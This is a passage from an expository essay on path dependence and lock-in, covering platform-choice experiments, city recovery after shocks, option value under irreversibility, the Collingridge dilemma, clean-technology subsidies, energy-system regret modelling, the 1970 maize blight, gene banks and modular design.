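Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Norway and got the same result. They then changed a single payoff. When one buyer moved to the better platform and the other stayed on the worse one with both sellers, the remaining buyer had no competition. They raised that buyer's payoff from 8 to 19. Once all four players were on the same platform, whether the better or the worse one, nobody could gain by moving away on their own, so standard theory still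 predicted no difference. But whenever someone tried to move, a player who stayed behind might now receive a large reward.

In the last set of rounds, the better platform's market share averaged 97% with the original payoffs and only 36% with the changed ones. With the changed payoffs, its share also depended on which platform had a head start. In comparable groups, it was 51% if the better platform had come first and 24% if the worse one had. The worse platform's head start also had a small effect with the original payoffs, which Hossain and Morgan had not found.

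Heggedal and Helland point out that these failures were not lock-in, because the groups did not settle on the worse platform. The players were failing to agree on a platform at all, and with the changed payoffs, 27% of them switched from one round to the next, compared with 4% originally.

Hossain and Morgan's experiment shows that a small group can escape from a bad standard when everyone can see the better one and switching is easy. It cannot support their broader conclusion, quoted by HKUST, that the danger of getting stuck with a bad standard is mostly "in the minds of theorists". Their players knew which platform was better, had no equipment to scrap or skills to relearn, and could choose again every round. In Arthur's model, adopters keep their first choice for good, and real buyers often learn what a technology is worth only after many people have adopted it.

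### Warning people in advance

Camuffo, Gambardella and Kazemi (2025), in *Internal initial conditions and path dependence*, asked whether people choose differently if they know about lock-in beforehand. According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trial designs, 1,500 managers were to take the role of Christopher Latham Sholes, the inventor of the typewriter, and choose one of three keyboard layouts. The safe layout scored 10 for resisting jams and 0 for speed, the fast layout scored 0 and 10, and a compromise scored 3 on both.

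A control group received no further information. The other managers read that switching layouts later would become difficult. Some of them also read that Sholes was optimistic about unforeseen developments, and some that he was pessimistic. In a second trial, Camuffo, Gambardella and Kazemi planned to tell another 750 managers about Sholes's optimism or pessimism without the warning about switching (*A Theory Based Analysis of Path Dependency (Part 2)*, 2024).

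*Awareness alone is not enough to escape*, an article from Bocconi, the researchers' university, reports that most participants chose the safe layout. The warning made a difference only when combined with optimism, in which case more managers chose the fast layout. The article explains this by loss aversion, meaning that people feel an immediate loss more strongly than a later gain. A warning that mistakes are permanent may make them even more cautious.

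A simpler possible explanation is that the managers worked out when each layout made sense. If switching will be easy, an inventor can take the safe layout now and change to the fast one once somebody solves the jamming. If switching will be hard and the jamming may never be solved, the safe layout is still a reasonable choice. Only someone who expects switching to be hard and the jamming to be solved has a good reason to take the fast layout at once. The researchers scored the fast layout as the best in the long run, but it was best only if the technology improved, and nobody in Sholes's position could have known that it would.

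### Bombed cities, portage towns and an air hub

Nobody can run a city's history twice, but wars and inventions have disturbed some places enough to show whether the old pattern comes back.

| Case | Disturbance | Did activity move? | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Wartime bombing | Yes | Yes, mostly within about 15 years |
| American portage towns | Loss of their original advantage | No | It never left |
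| German air hub | Division of the country | Yes, from Berlin to Frankfurt | No |

Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) studied Japanese cities after the Second World War. American bombers had attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings, and some cities had lost about half of their people to death and flight. Most cities returned to their earlier place in the size ranking within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends. If cities were large mainly because they had been large before, losses on that scale should have changed the ranking permanently.

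Japanese cities may have recovered from wartime bombing because harbours, plains and other features of the land largely determine where they grow, so only one long-run pattern was possible. But a system with two stable states also returns to its earlier state when a shock is too small to push it past the threshold between them. The bombing may have been such a shock, since survivors still owned their land, the streets and railway lines still ran where they had before, and people could expect their neighbours to come back. Davis and Weinstein later looked for such thresholds in eight manufacturing industries across 114 cities and found none. That favours the first explanation, though even larger shocks might have had a different result.

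Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012) studied American towns whose original advantage had disappeared. Boats travelling up rivers in the eastern United States had to stop at rapids, and people carried the goods around the rapids by land (a portage). Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up at these places, and some also used the falling water to power mills. Canals, railways and other sources of power made these advantages obsolete long ago, but the towns did not shrink back toward the size of their neighbours, which is an example of hysteresis.

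Old buildings and roads might have kept people in portage towns for a while after the portages became obsolete. Bleakley and Lin reasoned that, if so, these towns should have had more buildings and roads at that time than other places of the same density. They found little sign of this, so they think people and firms more likely stayed to be near one another. This shows that a town's site can depend on a cause that no longer exists, but not that another site would have been better, so Richmond may be a first-degree case of path dependence.

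In the German case, both the shock and its removal are easy to date. Before the Second World War, Berlin had the country's leading airport. When Germany was divided, East Germany surrounded West Berlin, and Frankfurt took over as the main hub. Germany reunified in 1990 and Berlin became the capital again, but Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf (2011) found no sign of the hub moving back to Berlin.

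To test whether Frankfurt kept the hub because it had since become the better location, Redding and colleagues compared how much traffic each city could attract. They concluded that the difference was small relative to the cost of building a new hub. A hub also attracts flights because passengers can change there to many others, an advantage Berlin could not regain one route at a time. Of the three studies, theirs is the clearest evidence that more than one lasting outcome was attainable. But it covers one industry in one country, and the two cities may have been about equally good for passengers.

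### Why some cases locked in and others did not

Nobody knows how common lock-in is. Puffert wrote in 2008 that economists could not yet assess its overall importance, and the cases they have studied are not a fair sample. Historians tend to pick standards that lasted, which makes lock-in look common. Experimenters tend to use small groups and choices that can be reversed without penalty, which makes it look rare. But the cases differ in ways that help explain their outcomes.

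One difference is whether a rival had time to build its own advantages. The bombing of Japan was over within a few years, and no new cities had grown up to replace the damaged ones. Germany's division lasted four decades, long enough for airlines to build their networks around Frankfurt.

The number of people who have to switch together also matters. In Hossain and Morgan's game, two were enough. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects may need every farm in the area to join in, because pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields make the method useless. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby found that when many farms were involved, persuading them all was often impractical. New pests or resistance to the chemicals sometimes led farmers to switch instead.

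Change is easier when somebody can both organise it and profit from it. North American railway companies earned more from through traffic once their tracks matched, and many had already merged into systems that covered several regions. No one was in that position with Britain's coal wagons until the government owned both the wagons and the railways.

Puffert finds that costly differences in railway gauge survived where a network had grown large before anyone saw the value of converting it. Australia and India took about a century to make substantial progress in converting theirs. In Spain, the difference in gauge at the French border became more costly as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but by then conversion was estimated to cost \$5 billion.

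## What it is worth to keep an option open, and when to act

The engineers who built isolated railways on unusual gauges could have waited to see whether the lines would one day join up, but their regions would then have gone without trains for years. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting and what they are likely to learn in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out how to compare the two.

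### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible developments with uncertain benefits, such as a dam in an unspoiled valley. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a town should build the dam if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this rule leads to too much building when people will know more later, because the town can still build next year if it waits but cannot get the valley back after building. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

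Suppose that a dam is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to a town, which makes it worth 10 on average. The town can put off the decision for a year while it studies the valley. The delay costs 5 in total, and the study reveals which value is the true one. If the news is good, the town builds the dam and gets 60. If the news is bad, it keeps the valley and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

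$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 60 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 - 5 = 25$$

The town should wait, even though the dam is worth building on average. Waiting costs 5, but the information gained is worth 20, because half the time it saves the town from losing 40. Bernanke (1980) gives the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which is that investors should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it costs more than the information is worth. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this reasoning doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, which does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

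### Two ways to measure it

In their 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. As in Dixit's model of entry, a firm that invests in a factory uses up its option, so the returns have to cover the value of that option as well as the cost of the factory.

Fisher thought that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to the one in environmental economics, which is often called quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why they differ, following a correction that Mensink and Requate published in 2005. The town's choices show the difference:

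| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now | 10 |
| Build in a year, having learned nothing | 5 |
| Decide in a year, after the study | 25 |

Quasi-option value is what the study is worth to a town that will wait anyway, which is 25 − 5 = 20. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the town gains from being allowed to wait, compared with the best it could do if it had to decide today, which is 25 − 10 = 15. The two values are equal in some cases, such as when the dam is worth 50 or −50 and waiting is free.

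If Dixit and Pindyck's option value is positive, the town should wait, but a positive quasi-option value is not enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose the dam is equally likely to be worth 100 or −20, so that building now is worth 40, and waiting is worth 45. The town would build without the study, so the study gives it a one-in-two chance of avoiding a loss of 20, which makes the quasi-option value 10. A planner who compared 10 with 40 would wrongly build at once, because a town that waits does not give up the 40. It can still build the dam a year later.

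### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Each row of the next table changes one condition in the original example.

| Condition | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 25 |
| The study reveals nothing | 10 | 5 |
| The study is right 80% of the time | 10 | 15 |
| Waiting carries a 60% risk of losing the project | 10 | 7 |
| The town can undo a bad dam for 6 | 27 | 25 |

If the study reveals nothing, the town loses 5 by waiting and gains nothing. Michael Aird (2023) says in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay can be better only if people expect to decide with better information or expect the action itself to improve. For example, cheaper turbines could justify a delay without any study if they raised the dam's value by more than 5.

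An unreliable study may not be worth waiting for either. If it is right 60% of the time or less, even an unfavorable result should not stop the town from building, so the study is useless. Waiting is better only when the study is right more than 70% of the time.

The town may also lose its chance to build if it waits, perhaps because the investor loses interest. If the probability of losing the chance is $q$, waiting is worth $30(1-q)-5$, which is less than 10 when $q$ is above one half. In that case the town should build now, even though it knows no more about the dam than before.

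In the last row, the town can take down a bad dam and restore the valley at a cost of $c$. Building now is then worth $30 - c/2$, which is more than the 25 from waiting if $c$ is below 10. If $c$ is between 10 and 40, the town would still remove a bad dam, but waiting for the study is better. So a cheap way to undo a mistake can be a reason to act sooner.

These figures assume that the town learns about the valley whether or not it builds, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. If the town can learn what a dam does to the valley only by running one, it learns nothing by waiting. It could build a small dam on a tributary instead. If this pilot is a tenth of the full project, a failure costs 4 and a success leads to the whole 60. With the same delay cost of 5, the pilot is worth 23.

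Few studies have estimated how large option values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica. In that study, uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits people in other countries. By contrast, a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a large option value. It asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water now and what they would pay if they could decide in a year, when they knew more. Their answers implied that they would need compensation for giving up that year of learning equal to more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

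### When delay is irreversible too

In the example, delay only costs a fee, but in climate policy it can do lasting damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite reasons for caution. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so people who expect to learn more may want to emit less now. But equipment that reduces emissions is expensive and hard to use for anything else, so the same people may want to buy less of it now.

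Suppose the project in the example is a cut in emissions, worth 60 if warming is severe and −40 if it is mild. If a year's delay permanently destroys 20 of the 60, waiting is worth 15 and is still better than acting now. If the delay destroys more than 30, acting now is better. The choice depends on how large the loss from delay is relative to the loss from cutting emissions when warming is mild, so calling one of these losses irreversible does not settle it.

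Kolstad studied the same problem in an earlier model, which Pindyck summarises. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should emit at first. If some of the cost is sunk, the prospect of learning can justify either higher or lower early emissions.

A long-lived gas also limits later choices less than one might think, because people who emit too much this decade can usually make up for it by emitting less in the next. This fails only if they would need to cut emissions below zero. Simulations in Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) showed no significant effect from the build-up of gas and a small one from sunk investment. Later models differ on which effect is stronger.

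In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calculated how long a government should wait before ending emissions of a pollutant. In his example, factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the pollutant in the air disappears annually. Ending the emissions costs an unrecoverable \$2 billion. Each ton in the air currently does \$20 of harm a year, but this figure changes randomly, with an annual volatility of 20%. The discount rate is 4%.

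Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm exceeds \$16 a ton. In Pindyck's model, it should wait until the harm reaches \$32. At \$20, for example, acting at once would bring a net gain of \$0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth \$0.78 billion. If volatility is 40%, the threshold rises to about \$60.

The threshold is lower for a pollutant that lasts longer, because delay then does more permanent harm, but even if the pollutant never disappeared, the threshold would be about \$21, twice what the ordinary rule would give. In this model, greater uncertainty always means more delay. Pindyck's explanation is that acting commits the government to the whole cost, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. He found the same effect when the government could cut emissions in small steps, because each step is a permanent commitment.

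This explanation assumes that all the costs are sunk and that harm accumulates smoothly, as it does in Pindyck's model. Both assumptions often fail. Pindyck acknowledges that the first may be extreme, since a government can sometimes relax a policy and save part of the money. And if the climate has a threshold, as some lakes and ocean currents do, one more month of emissions may do far more damage than the month before.

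### Decisions that keep coming back

A single decision to wait does not keep an option open permanently. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) discusses this problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement could ally itself with a political party, grow much larger, or relax its standards of honesty, and each of these would be easier to do than to undo. Schubert and Garfinkel measure a step's reversibility by the inverse of the direct cost of undoing it.

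A movement that can take such a step at any time will probably take it in the end. If the chance is 2% each year, the chance over a century is 87%. The risk also grows with the number of people who can act alone. If ten organisations each have a 5% chance of ruining the movement's reputation, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Schubert and Garfinkel cite a remedy proposed by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, in which members agree not to take such steps against the wishes of the group.

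They also think people tend to know least about the steps that are hardest to reverse, because they have usually never tried them. This strengthens the case for research and small trials, but it does not show that such a step is wrong. A movement may do much more good if it grows, and in that case it should grow even if it can never shrink again.

Aird, who largely agrees with Schubert and Garfinkel, warns against exaggerating how permanent a step is. Suppose campaigners persuade politicians to pay attention to an issue and later regret it. If the campaigners stop, the politicians may return to other concerns. Or the issue may become obvious to everyone a few years later, in which case the campaign only made politicians notice it sooner. Waiting is also risky, because campaigners may miss the one moment when a law is open to change.

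### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Unlike the town in the example, people who try to influence the distant future know neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue for giving priority to the long-term future, imagine people in the Middle Ages with the same aim. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution.

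This leads to a more radical objection to option value. Suppose waiting looks better than acting by 15, but consequences nobody has thought of could change the difference by up to 50 in either direction. The advantage of waiting then lies between −35 and 65. If the evidence favours no number in that range over another, neither course is better in expectation, and adding a benefit of 1 to either would not change that. The objection also applies to keeping options open, because doing so has unforeseen effects too. For example, a movement that stays small to remain flexible may allow a worse movement to grow in its place.

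One approach is to prefer actions that are easier to reverse, because some well-meant actions will turn out badly and nobody can predict which. In a simple version of this rule, a person subtracts a penalty from an action's expected value in proportion to how hard it would be to undo. She needs to be able to correct a mistake once it appears, but she doesn't have to foresee it.

That reply works best when harm stays close to its cause. Someone who spreads a false rumour can correct the friend she told, but not the strangers who heard it from him. To undo a mistake, people must also notice it, trace it to the action and want to put it right. Whether they will do so in a hundred years is as hard to predict as anything else about the distant future. Preferring reversible actions therefore doesn't fully answer the objection, but it is sensible for a dam or a traffic rule, where people can observe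 most of the important effects within a few years.

### Paying too much for options

People can also value their options too highly. In 2004 Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published four experiments with a computer game in which players earned money by clicking inside rooms behind three doors. Players had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one up. All three doors stayed available for some players, while for others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and eventually disappeared unless they went back to it.

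The players whose doors could disappear switched rooms more often, using clicks to keep options of little value. They continued to do this even with practice and information about what the rooms paid. In the last experiment, players could bring back a lost door whenever they wanted, so they would have kept the same flexibility if they had let it go. They still tried to keep it, and Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was a more likely motive than a wish for flexibility.

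The worked example suggests a check on this tendency. An option has value only if there is a realistic chance that its holder will use it. If the town would build the dam whatever the study's result, it should not pay 5 for the study. Someone who keeps paying to preserve an alternative should be able to say what news would make her choose it and how likely that news is.

### The Collingridge dilemma

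The valley stays as it is during the town's study, but a new technology keeps spreading while people study it. David Collingridge described the resulting problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

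One of his examples was lead in petrol. Lead stopped engines from knocking, which let car makers build engines with higher compression, and refineries adapted to supply the fuel. When governments later wanted to remove the lead, they had to deal with the engines and the refineries as well.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In a later book on large-scale technology, he listed features that make correction difficult, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and the need for special infrastructure. For example, a company that spends ten years building one huge power station depends on a forecast of demand ten years ahead, whereas adding a small plant every two years would let it correct its forecast each time.

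In the worked example, building now was better than waiting if the town could undo a bad dam for less than 10. Suppose that undoing it costs 2 at first and that the cost doubles every year as farms and factories come to rely on the dam. If the town finds the fault within two years, undoing the dam costs no more than 8, so building first was better. After three years it costs 16, and the town should have paid for the study instead. The town is more likely to keep the cost below 10 if it monitors the dam to find faults sooner, or slows the growth in dependence on it. If the cost grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, undoing the dam after three years would still cost less than 7.

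Critics have questioned how often ignorance is the real obstacle. Public-health scientists in the United States warned of the danger of leaded fuel in the 1920s, when few cars used it. Governments allowed it anyway, so more knowledge then might have made little difference without more power to act on it. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that people usually know something about a technology's purposes and risks from the start and can use this knowledge to guide its development.

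In a 2019 article on Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied how people discussed the device online and found that the device was already affecting what they meant by privacy. If a technology changes the values people judge it by, waiting for better information also gives those values time to change. Later users may approve of something that earlier people would have had good reason to prevent, and it is not obvious whose judgment should count.

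### What delay costs when the leader keeps improving

Pindyck's government can end emissions for \$2 billion whenever it chooses. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, 2012) models an economy in which ending emissions becomes harder every year. Firms produce goods with clean and dirty inputs, and scientists choose which kind of technology to improve. Scientists earn more where the market is larger and where they can build on better technology. They also earn more where the input is scarce and expensive, which favours the weaker technology.

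Which of these influences wins depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 3$, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty inputs reduces their use relative to clean ones by about 3%. Let $A_d$ and $A_c$ be the productivity of dirty and clean technology, and let $\alpha$ be the share of machines in production costs. Research on dirty technology then pays more than research on clean technology by a factor of roughly

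$$\left(\frac{A_d}{A_c}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, scientists go to the technology that is already ahead, and its lead grows. The leading technology in Arthur's model has a similar advantage, but it comes from the number of users instead of from research.

Suppose that dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, $\alpha$ is one third and $\varepsilon$ is 3. Dirty research then pays about 2.5 times as much as clean research, so a government subsidy has to raise the profits from clean research by about 150% to attract the scientists. If the scientists improve whichever technology they work on by 2% a year, clean technology catches up in 35 years. After that, clean research pays better even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end.

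If the government waits ten years to act, dirty technology is about 2.4 times as productive as clean technology. Dirty research then pays about 3.3 times as much as clean research, and clean technology takes 45 years to catch up. Each year of delay therefore adds a year of subsidy and increases the subsidy needed. The economy grows more slowly while the subsidy lasts because scientists are working on the less productive technology. Dirty production also grows during the delay, and if it has done too much damage by the time the government acts, no subsidy can prevent a disaster.

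Even when clean technology has taken the lead, dirty production does not necessarily fall. A richer economy demands more of everything, including dirty inputs. With $\alpha$ at one third, there are three possibilities:

| Elasticity of substitution | Dirty production after clean technology leads | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Shrinks | A temporary subsidy, if it starts early enough |
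| Between 1 and 1.5 | Keeps growing | Permanent intervention |
| Below 1 | Grows along with clean production | An end to long-run growth |

The conclusion that a temporary subsidy is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy being above $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.5 here. In 2017 Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte estimated the elasticity at about 2 in electricity generation and nearly 3 in other industries. Both estimates are above 1.5, but they come from years when clean energy had a small share. Replacing the first coal plants with wind power is easier than replacing the last ones, because the wind does not always blow. The elasticity may fall as clean energy spreads, unless storage also gets cheaper.

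The model also assumes that clean research cannot build on advances in dirty technology, although some advances in materials and electronics help both. Building on them would narrow the gap and make a delay less costly than the figures above suggest.

A government can subsidize clean research early, while the dirty technology's lead is still small, without choosing between solar, wind and nuclear power. It can make that choice later, when people know more about each.

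## Keeping alternatives in use or in reserve

A government can put off choosing between solar, wind and nuclear power only if all three will still be available when it decides. Someone has to keep building each kind of plant, or at least preserve the designs and employ a few people who understand them, and that costs money. Nobody can afford to keep every alternative available, so it helps to know which commitments would rule out the most alternatives.

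### Finding the commitments that close the most

Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues measured this in a model of an industrial site in Germany (*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, 2026). The site needs steam, heating, cooling and electricity. Its managers must decide how much of each of 14 kinds of equipment to have at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2045, without knowing future prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon permits.

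For each of seven price scenarios, the researchers worked out the cheapest plan for someone who knew the prices in advance. The *regret* of any other plan is the percentage by which it costs more in that scenario. Plans made for a single scenario had worst-case regrets of 6.1% to 30.9%, because each left the site unable to switch between gas and hydrogen. The plan with the smallest worst-case regret, 2.2%, connected the site to both grids and used boilers that can burn either fuel.

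Schricker and colleagues then explored all the plans whose regret stays below a chosen limit in every scenario. Each decision takes a range of values across these plans. They fixed one decision and measured the proportion of its range that each of the other decisions kept. The average of these proportions is the *conditional range*. It is 1 if fixing the decision leaves the other ranges intact and near 0 if it settles almost everything else.

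Suppose a site needs at least 10 megawatts of heating and can afford 12, from gas boilers, electric boilers or both. At first, it can install anything from 0 to 12 megawatts of electric boilers. Once it has installed 5 megawatts of gas boilers, it must install between 5 and 7 megawatts of electric ones, a range 17% as wide as the original. If it could afford 16 megawatts, the same gas boilers would leave a range of 5 to 11 megawatts, which is 38% of the original 0 to 16.

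At the German site, a typical decision left the other decisions 73% of their ranges when the limit on regret was 2.5%, and 96% when it was 10%. The ranges themselves also widened as the limit rose, and the first extra spending widened them most. On average, they were 30% as wide at a limit of 2.5% as at 10%, and about 60% as wide at 3.5%.

Decisions to add more equipment than the site needed restricted other decisions the most. At the 2.5% limit, they left the other decisions 58% of their ranges, while decisions of other kinds left 87%. Spare capacity uses money that could have paid for something else, so buying it can remove more options than it adds. But the model does not include breakdowns, which may give a real site good reason to keep a spare boiler.

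Some commitments don't reduce flexibility. At the 2.5% limit, every acceptable plan included signing large contracts for renewable electricity in 2025 and installing some heat storage from 2030, so the managers can go ahead with those minimum amounts.

These figures hold only for the seven scenarios, and an eighth could only narrow the ranges. The model also fixes all investments at the start, although real managers could revise their plans in 2035. More importantly for lock-in, the method works only if there are no economies of scale. A commitment can therefore use up the budget or meet the demand, but it cannot make its own technology cheaper, as it can in Arthur's model. Where increasing returns are strong, the conditional range probably understates how much an early commitment closes off later options.

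### The maize blight of 1970

An alternative can survive in reserve even if hardly anyone uses it. A well-known test of such a reserve came in 1970, when a fungus attacked most of the maize in the United States.

American farmers grew hybrid maize, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. To stop one line from pollinating itself, the companies hired crews to pull off its tassels, the male flowers. They no longer needed the crews once breeders began using a type of maize from Texas that makes no fertile pollen. This trait lies in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 contained Texas cytoplasm. Farmers could still choose among many hybrids, but the effective number of cytoplasms was only about 1.5.

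In the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls an earlier warning, a 1968 outbreak of a different disease, yellow leaf blight. In the seed companies' fields, the plants with Texas cytoplasm were badly diseased, while the normal plants grown to pollinate them were almost healthy. When Worf advised the companies to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, the chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked the "young man" whether he knew what he was saying.

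Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease until a new race of the fungus adapted to Texas cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) traces the mutation to the Philippines in 1961 and its first appearance in the Corn Belt to 1969. In 1970 the blight spread from the southeastern states in late winter to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. According to Bauer, blight and drought together cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels, or 15%, from a forecast of 4.8 billion. Maps in *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) show very low yields in the southeast and the southern Corn Belt, but normal or good yields in the north and west.

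Farmers could do little about the disease on their own. They could not change the cytoplasm of plants already in the ground, and the wind carried spores from one state to the next. Switching to another hybrid did not help if it had the same cytoplasm. The following year, Sumner and Littrell, plant pathologists at the University of Georgia, found that ploughing under the infected remains of the last crop reduced the damage to plants with Texas cytoplasm until the end of May, when the early ones were just beginning to form tassels. Planting in March instead of April also helped. These measures could delay the disease, but the plants remained susceptible.

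The remedy was to return to normal cytoplasm, which the companies could do because they had never stopped growing it. Plants with Texas cytoplasm make no pollen, so breeders maintain such a line by crossing it with a fertile line that has the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. The companies therefore already had normal versions of the lines they had converted, but they had to multiply the seed and once again hire crews to pull tassels. According to *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, teaching notes from North Dakota State University, the replacement hybrids did not perform quite as well.

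Pataky (2020) reports that researchers had identified the cause of the epidemic and a likely remedy by late summer 1970. The remedy was in place after one cycle of seed production, and two years after the epidemic the average yield was 10% above the previous record.

Bauer attributes the good harvest of 1971 more to the weather than to the reserve. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July held the fungus back, though about 55% of the Corn Belt's maize still had slight or mild infections. There was not enough normal seed for everyone, although farmers outside the deep South planted 5% to 20% more of it than expected, especially where the blight had been worst. The harvest of 1972 is better evidence that the reserve worked, because by then the companies had replaced the susceptible seed.

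Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that the breeders were unlucky, not grossly negligent. Donald Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about the susceptibility. Worf's warning weakens this defence, though it concerned another fungus. In any case, nobody had kept the normal lines to guard against blight, a danger that almost no one foresaw. The lines were useful against it because they differed from the main crop in the one respect that mattered.

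### Gene banks

Most crop reserves are much further from use on farms. Gene banks dry and freeze seeds of old varieties and wild relatives so that breeders can use them later. In 2010 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted about 7.4 million samples in some 1,750 banks, but estimated that fewer than a third were distinct.

Storing duplicates elsewhere protects a seed bank's collection. During the Syrian civil war, an international research centre lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo. It had already sent duplicates to the seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, and from 2015 it withdrew some of them and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

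The maize companies needed only to multiply seed that was already almost identical to what farmers were planting. Turning a stored sample into a crop takes much longer. Around 1970, rice breeders in the Philippines needed resistance to grassy stunt virus. They tested more than 6,000 samples and found useful resistance in only one, a wild rice from India. After years of crossing, the first resistant varieties reached farmers in 1974, but a new strain of the virus overcame the resistance in the early 1980s.

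Stored seeds also die slowly, so curators have to regrow them from time to time, and rare genes can be lost by chance each time. If a rare type makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a maize sample and the curator regrows 50 plants, there is a 37% chance that none of them carries it. Coconut and cocoa seeds do not survive drying and freezing. A frozen variety also can't adapt to pests, which keep evolving in the field.

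### Why use preserves more than storage

An archive also can't preserve knowledge that nobody wrote down. In the 2000s, the US government needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s, had kept few records of the process, and had almost no staff left who knew how to make it. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that problems making it had added \$69 million to the cost and delayed the work by about a year. Engineers at Los Alamos later found that the old process had depended on an impurity in the raw material that the cleaner modern process removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even detailed records might have left it out.

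A factory that had made a little Fogbank every year would have kept its workers, its suppliers and probably the impurity. Using alternatives side by side can also reveal faults in the leading option. Worf saw the weakness of Texas cytoplasm because plants with normal cytoplasm were growing in the next row.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, proposed a way in 2007 to judge which mix of alternatives to keep. He separates *variety* (how many options there are), *balance* (how evenly people use them) and *disparity* (how different they are from one another). The effective number of options covers only variety and balance. In its simplest form, Stirling's measure adds up the differences between all pairs of options, weighted by their shares:

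$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference between options $i$ and $j$. Suppose it is 0.2 between coal and gas, which are both fossil fuels, and 1 between wind and either of them.

| Electricity supply | Effective number | Stirling's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Half coal, half gas | 2 | 0.05 |
| Half coal, half wind | 2 | 0.25 |
| A third each | 3 | 0.24 |

Adding gas to an even mix of coal and wind raises the effective number but slightly lowers Stirling's measure, because two thirds of the supply now comes from similar sources. Stirling's measure depends on how different the user judges the sources to be, and that judgment depends on the danger being considered. Coal and gas are similar if the danger is a carbon tax, but not if it is a broken pipeline. Before 1968, a breeder would have had good reason to rate Texas and normal maize as almost identical.

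Parallel use fails when too few people use the less common option to train newcomers or keep its suppliers in business. It also fails when both options depend on the same thing. For example, having a choice of two airlines doesn't help a traveller if the airport they both use is closed.

### Replacing one part at a time

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School describe a cheaper way to keep options open than maintaining a second complete system. Engineers can build a single system from modules, which are parts that people can replace separately. The book's main example is IBM's System/360 family of computers, announced in 1964. IBM fixed in advance how the parts would connect, so its engineers could improve a disk drive without redesigning the processor, and other firms soon sold drives for IBM machines.

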